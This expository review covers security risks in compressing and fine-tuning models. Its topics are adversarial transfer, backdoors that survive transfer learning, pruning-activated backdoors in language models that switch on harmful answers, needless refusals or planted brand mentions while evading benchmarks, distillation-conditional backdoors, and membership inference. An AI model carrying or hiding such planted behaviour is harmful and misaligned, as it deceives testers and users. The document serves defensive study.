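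The study compared two kinds of pruning. Post-training pruning removed the least active 30% of units from one block of the finished network, then fine-tuned the network. During training, soft filter pruning repeatedly set the smallest 10% of filters in each layer to zero, but let them become nonzero again in the next epoch. It deleted the filters that were still zero at the end.

Patterns made on the post-training copies harmed the original as much as patterns made on the original did, while those made on the soft-pruned network were about half as harmful to it. On CIFAR-10, the soft-pruned network was also noticeably harder to fool with patterns from the other networks, but its clean accuracy was only 79.5%, compared with 94.0% for the original.

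Matachana and colleagues conclude that pruning during training gives a network different features and so different weaknesses. That may be true, but soft filter pruning apparently didn't start from the fully trained original network, so the two networks would probably have differed even without pruning. They didn't include a second, separately trained unpruned network in their comparison, which would have helped show how much of the protection comes from pruning.

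Universal patterns fooled every network less often on SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, perhaps because digits vary less in shape than animals and vehicles do. The soft-pruned network again resisted patterns made on other networks. This effect was stronger when its training included either mixup, which blends pairs of training images and their labels, or cutout, which blanks out a random square of each image. With either method, patterns made on the soft-pruned network also stopped working on the others, and clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

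When direct attacks aimed for a particular wrong class, soft filter pruning made them less successful for seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes but slightly more successful on SVHN.

The protection that quantisation appeared to give the CIFAR-10 network was probably gradient masking. Patterns made directly on the quantised versions caused errors on 54% to 63% of images, but patterns transferred from the original or the post-training copies caused errors on at least 67%. Without masking, the direct attack should have caused more errors. On SVHN, quantisation made little difference to either kind of attack.

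Attacks can also carry over from a compressed model to the original. Someone who extracts a compressed model from a phone or camera can use it to prepare attacks on the full model running online. Matachana and colleagues suggest giving different devices differently compressed versions, so that no single attack pattern works on all of them. Their results suggest that this would help little if every version were made by compressing the same network after training.

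### Removing what the new task does not need

Fine-tuned copies inherit weaknesses for a similar reason. Suppose a developer takes a public network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object, 59 of them birds, and fine-tunes it on a small collection of bird photographs. Fine-tuning hardly changes the weights that have little to do with birds, because changing them would do little to improve performance on the new photographs. An adversarial image that exploits those weights in the public network will probably also fool the bird classifier.

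Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ReMoS*, tried to reduce the defects that a fine-tuned network inherits from the original model, including adversarial weaknesses and backdoors. Their method records which neurons respond to images from the new task, uses this to judge which weights are relevant, sets the others to zero and then fine-tunes the network. They report that this cut inherited defects by 63% to 86% on vision tasks and by 40% to 61% on language tasks, with an average accuracy loss of 3%.

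How strongly a neuron responds is only an indirect sign of whether the task needs it. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering*, instead search for the weights that produce good accuracy on the new task. Their method, SEAM, adds a new output layer $h$ to the original network and looks for a mask $m$ that minimises

$$L(\theta \odot m,\, h) + \frac{\alpha}{p} \sum_{i=1}^{p} m_i$$

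Here $L$ is the loss on the new task, and the second term is the share of the $p$ weights that the mask keeps, multiplied by a constant $\alpha$. The search goes as follows:

1. Keep every weight at first, and give each one an adjustable relevance score.
2. Run the masked network on the new task's data and compute both terms.
3. Update the scores and the output layer by gradient descent, but leave the original weights $\theta$ as they are. A weight stays in the network while its score is above zero.
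4. Repeat until the total stops falling, then fine-tune the reduced network in the ordinary way.

Narrow tasks needed few weights. A VGG16 network cut down to recognise one CIFAR-10 class kept on average 0.62 million of its 15.25 million weights and was slightly more accurate at that task than the full network.

To measure inheritance, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two public ImageNet networks on five new tasks: recognising birds, dogs, flowers, indoor scenes and human actions. They made adversarial images on the public network and measured the share that the fine-tuned network got wrong, called the inheritance rate here. The table gives clean accuracy followed by the inheritance rate, both averaged over the five tasks.

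| Method | ResNet18 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 80% / 79% | 85% / 66% |
| ReMoS, then fine-tuning | 74% / 40% | 82% / 19% |
| SEAM, then fine-tuning | 79% / 19% | 84% / 14% |

Across both networks, SEAM cut the inheritance rate from 73% to 16%. The two SEAM networks had inheritance rates of 19% and 14%, slightly below the 21% and 16% of clean images they misclassified, so almost nothing of the prepared attack seems to have remained.

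ReMoS did worse here than in its own paper, with an average rate of 40% on ResNet18 instead of 15%. Qi and colleagues attribute the difference to dropout, a common training technique that randomly switches off units, which the ReMoS paper used and their main test did not. With dropout, the rates on ResNet18 were 44% for ordinary fine-tuning, 20% for ReMoS and 12% for SEAM. Dropout therefore removed almost half of the inherited weakness without deleting any weights.

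It is also unclear how much the choice of which weights to remove matters. SEAM removed about half of the weights in these networks, while ReMoS removed only 10% and 3%, and Qi and colleagues attribute SEAM's lower inheritance to this difference. They did not test a network with half its weights removed at random, which would show whether the weights need to be chosen by relevance or whether removing that many is enough.

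These methods also defend only against attacks prepared on the original. An attacker who obtains the fine-tuned weights can still compute new adversarial images.

### Backdoors that survive transfer learning

A retrained network can also inherit a backdoor. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg trained a network to read American traffic signs correctly unless they carried a small added mark, then retrained it on untampered Swedish data. The mark still reduced the network's accuracy on Swedish signs by 25% on average.

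More recent attacks survive much better. They plant a backdoor in an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features. Developers often download an encoder and train only a few new layers on top of it, which leaves the backdoor untouched. The attacker doesn't need to know how the developer will train those layers, but does have to choose a target class from the developer's task, such as a particular traffic sign.

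*Secure Transfer Learning* (Zhang, Zhou et al., 2025) tested five such attacks. In BadEncoder and DRUPE, the attacker modifies the encoder directly. In CTRL, SSLBackdoor and CorruptEncoder, the attacker only adds poisoned images to the encoder's training data. The table shows some of the results, with accuracy followed by attack success rate. Attack success rate here means the share of images with the trigger that the classifier assigns to the attacker's class.

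| Attack, and data for the encoder → new task | No defence | Distillation | T-Core |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder, CIFAR-10 → STL | 76.6 / 98.5 | 54.5 / 3.5 | 76.3 / 0.9 |
| DRUPE, STL → German traffic signs | 65.1 / 85.0 | 53.7 / 0.7 | 85.9 / 1.0 |
| CTRL, CIFAR-10 → CIFAR-10 | 75.3 / 44.9 | 62.4 / 1.7 | 62.4 / 0.7 |
| CorruptEncoder, ImageNet → ten ImageNet classes | 82.4 / 58.5 | 69.6 / 4.7 | 84.5 / 0.4 |

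Without a defence, the directly modified encoders passed on their backdoors almost intact. Poisoning the training data worked less reliably. CTRL, for example, had a success rate of only 6.5% on traffic signs.

The distillation defence trains a student from fresh weights to reproduce the encoder's features on clean images. It usually removed most of the backdoor but also reduced accuracy. It sometimes failed on images of house numbers, where the DRUPE attack still succeeded 50.1% of the time after distillation on images from the new task and 57.7% after distillation on clean images from the encoder's original training set. A student can therefore inherit a backdoor even when it starts from fresh weights. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the student copies features indiscriminately, and that noisy images, such as house numbers with stray digits at the edges, help transfer the backdoor.

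### Pruning as a defence against backdoors

Pruning should remove a backdoor if the backdoor uses neurons that ordinary images leave idle. In the defence proposed in *Fine-Pruning* (Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2018), the defender runs clean images through the network, deletes the least active neurons and then fine-tunes the rest on clean data. Fine-tuning is included because an attacker who expects pruning can put the backdoor in neurons that clean images also use. In some cases, pruning and fine-tuning together cut the attack success rate to 0% and reduced clean accuracy by only 0.4%.

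Pruning the least active units, a defence against backdoors, doesn't work against universal perturbations. When Matachana and colleagues tried it, the pruned networks were about as easy to fool as before. They infer that universal perturbations exploit units that ordinary images regularly activate. Unlike a backdoor, which an attacker adds to a network, a universal perturbation exploits what the network learned by itself, so there may be no separate part to remove.

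Newer backdoors are also harder to prune. Fine-Pruning needs data that the defender knows to be clean, and a defender who downloads both the encoder and the dataset may not have any. Channel Lipschitz Pruning uses only the weights. It computes an upper limit on how strongly each channel (the output of one filter) can respond to a change in its input, and deletes channels whose limit is unusually high for their layer.

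Zhang and colleagues tried this method at 101 thresholds against backdoors in the encoder, in the new task's data and in both. Accuracy and attack success rate fell almost together, so no threshold gave high accuracy and a low attack success rate. In a network trained from scratch on poisoned data, channels with higher limits tended to react more strongly to the trigger. A poisoned encoder showed no clear relationship of this kind, so the method deleted the wrong channels.

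T-Core, the defence that Zhang and colleagues propose, looks for parts of the network it can trust instead of trying to recognise the backdoor:

1. It selects a few training images from each class that stay in the largest cluster in every layer and keep the same neighbours from one layer to the next. Poisoned images rarely do both. In 212 of 225 tests, the selection contained no poisoned images at all.
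2. It uses these images to find more clean ones, until it has a trusted subset of the data.
3. It deliberately damages the encoder's performance by changing a small set of scaling parameters, then learns which channels help most to restore accuracy on the trusted images.
4. It keeps about 90% of the channels, resets the others to new starting values, and trains them together with the output layers on a growing pool of trusted images.

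T-Core reduced attack success to below 10% in the main tests of each kind of poisoning. Its accuracy was high partly because it could retrain some of the encoder for the new task, whereas the distillation defence in the table kept its distilled encoders fixed. Resetting channels resembles the way ReMoS and SEAM discard weights before fine-tuning, but T-Core checks its choice of channels against data that there is reason to trust.

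### Behaviour that pruning switches on

In the attacks described so far, the weakness exists before anyone narrows the model, so a thorough test of the original could in principle reveal it. Egashira and colleagues, however, created language models whose harmful behaviour appears only after pruning. The behaviour comes from weights that pruning keeps, and other weights cancel it until pruning deletes them.

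For example, suppose one large weight in a unit adds 3 to the score for a harmful answer, and thirty small weights each subtract 0.1. The total is zero, so the unit has no effect. Pruning deletes the small weights, and the score rises by 3. The attack works without any special words in the prompt, and the user unknowingly completes it by pruning the model.

In this threat model, the attacker controls the model until its release and has no influence afterwards. For instance, the attacker might upload a modified version of a popular model to a sharing platform. The attacker knows which pruning methods are available in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, but not which method, sparsity or calibration data the user will choose.

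Not knowing which pruning method the user would choose hardly hindered the attacker, because different methods mostly rank the same weights as least important. In most cases, pruning removed over 99% of the weights that had been hiding the behaviour, even though the attacker and the user used different calibration text.

Egashira and colleagues attacked five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 2, Gemma 2 and Mistral. They planted one of three behaviours: answering harmful requests, refusing harmless ones, or mentioning McDonald's in unrelated answers. The table shows how often three of the models displayed the planted behaviour before and after pruning.

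| Behaviour | Model | Unpruned | Magnitude, 20% sparsity | SparseGPT, 50% | Wanda, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers | Qwen | 9.3% | 95.7% | 86.7% | 93.0% |
| | Llama | 2.0% | 92.3% | 36.0% | 92.3% |
| | OLMo | 3.0% | 94.3% | 89.3% | 80.7% |
| Needless refusals | Qwen | 1.1% | 93.9% | 67.8% | 98.4% |
| | Llama | 0.5% | 95.5% | 78.3% | 97.3% |
| | OLMo | 2.1% | 92.7% | 98.7% | 97.2% |
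| Mentions of McDonald's | Qwen | 0.1% | 92.2% | 62.1% | 99.5% |
| | Llama | 0.1% | 94.3% | 34.0% | 98.8% |
| | OLMo | 0.9% | 61.5% | 53.2% | 96.6% |

Pruning can weaken refusals by accident, but that explains only a small part of these results. After the same pruning, unattacked models gave harmful answers at most 22% of the time and almost never mentioned McDonald's.

Tests on the released models would have raised little suspicion. The attack changed average scores on five standard benchmarks by between −2.9 and +1.2 points. Before pruning, the attacked Llama answered 2.0% of harmful requests, compared with 7.3% for the genuine model, so it looked safer.

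The attack was much less reliable against SparseGPT, particularly on Llama. At 20% sparsity, Llama gave harmful answers 22.0% of the time and mentioned McDonald's 9.1% of the time. With 2:4 sparsity, it gave harmful answers 19.3% of the time, almost the same as the 18.7% for an unattacked pruned Llama. SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights, which makes the result harder for an attacker to predict.

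### Defences against pruning-activated attacks

Egashira and colleagues tested several defences on the models that gave harmful answers. One was to calibrate the pruning on harmful requests paired with refusals instead of ordinary text. In models pruned to 50% sparsity with SparseGPT, this reduced the rate of harmful answers from 36–89% to 0.1–3.7%, but it also lowered benchmark scores by an average of 3.6 points. In models pruned with Wanda, the rate stayed at 87–93%. A likely reason is that Wanda doesn't adjust the remaining weights to the calibration data.

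Another defence was to put back the 5% of weights with the lowest importance scores, in the hope that these were the ones hiding the behaviour. With scores from the model before the attack, which identify the right weights, harmful answers fell to between 0% and 14%. But a real user has only the attacked model, and scores from that model left rates between 3% and 75% because the attack had changed the ranking.

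Fine-tuning the pruned model on general instructions improved its benchmark scores but left the harmful behaviour in place. When half of the fine-tuning examples were refusals of harmful requests, the behaviour almost disappeared after five training steps. This remedy requires the user to know which behaviour to correct, and the test covered only one model. Quantising the pruned model made little difference.

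The obvious precaution is to test the pruned model as well as the released one. Standard safety tests would probably catch a model that answers nine in ten harmful requests, but they would be less likely to catch an attack like the McDonald's one, because a tester would have to guess which word or opinion the attacker had planted. Related attacks use quantisation or fine-tuning as the trigger, so the same precaution applies to any change a user makes after downloading a model.

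### A backdoor that appears only in the student

A similar attack works through distillation. *Taught Well Learned Ill* (2025) describes image classifiers that behave normally on images containing the trigger but pass a working backdoor to their student models, even if the distillation data are clean. The paper calls this a distillation-conditional backdoor.

A student has fresh weights, so the attacker can't rely on compression deleting the part of the network that hides the backdoor. The backdoor has to pass through the teacher's outputs on ordinary images. The attacker therefore simulates a student while training the teacher, and adjusts the teacher so that the simulated student learns the backdoor but the teacher doesn't show it. Checking the distillation data would not reveal the problem, as with the language models of König and colleagues, where harmless answers passed on a teacher's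 unsafe behaviour. Testing the teacher would not reveal it either, so a developer who distils an untrusted model has to examine the student.

### Finding out who was in the training data

Some attackers try to learn about the training data instead of changing the model's behaviour. In membership inference, the attacker has a record, such as a patient's scan, and wants to know whether the model was trained on it. If the model was trained on a cancer clinic's records, confirming that the scan was among them reveals that the person was a patient there.

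The attack works because networks tend to be more confident on records they trained on. Suppose a network gives the right class a probability of at least 90% for nine in ten training records and eight in ten other records. An attacker who guesses that a record was in the training set whenever the probability reaches 90% will be right 55% of the time on an equal mixture of the two, barely better than chance. If only six in ten of the other records reached 90%, the attacker would be right 65% of the time.

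Pruning can widen this gap. Yuan and Zhang (2022), in *Membership Inference Attacks and Defenses in Neural Network Pruning*, point out that developers usually retrain a pruned network on the same data. Retraining can lead the network to memorise more of those examples, and it changes predictions on training records differently from predictions on new ones. The size of the difference also varies between classes. Their attack trains a separate network to recognise these patterns, and identified training records in pruned models more accurately than eight earlier attacks.

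Yuan and Zhang's defence adds a penalty to the retraining step. For pairs of training examples, it sorts the probabilities in each of the network's predictions from largest to smallest, then applies a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the sorted predictions. Because of the sorting, the penalty depends on how confident the predictions are, not on which class they favour. This makes the network less likely to become extremely confident on the examples it has memorised best. Yuan and Zhang report that the defence reduced the leak while preserving sparsity and accuracy.

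Pruning may reduce how much a network leaks about its training data, because a smaller network has less room to memorise individual records. *Against Membership Inference Attack: Pruning is All You Need* (2020) proposes pruning as a defence for this reason. But retraining the pruned network on the same records may increase memorisation again, which could make it leak more than the original. If so, the overall effect depends on how much a developer prunes and retrains. A privacy test on the original network therefore can't replace one on the pruned network after its final round of training.
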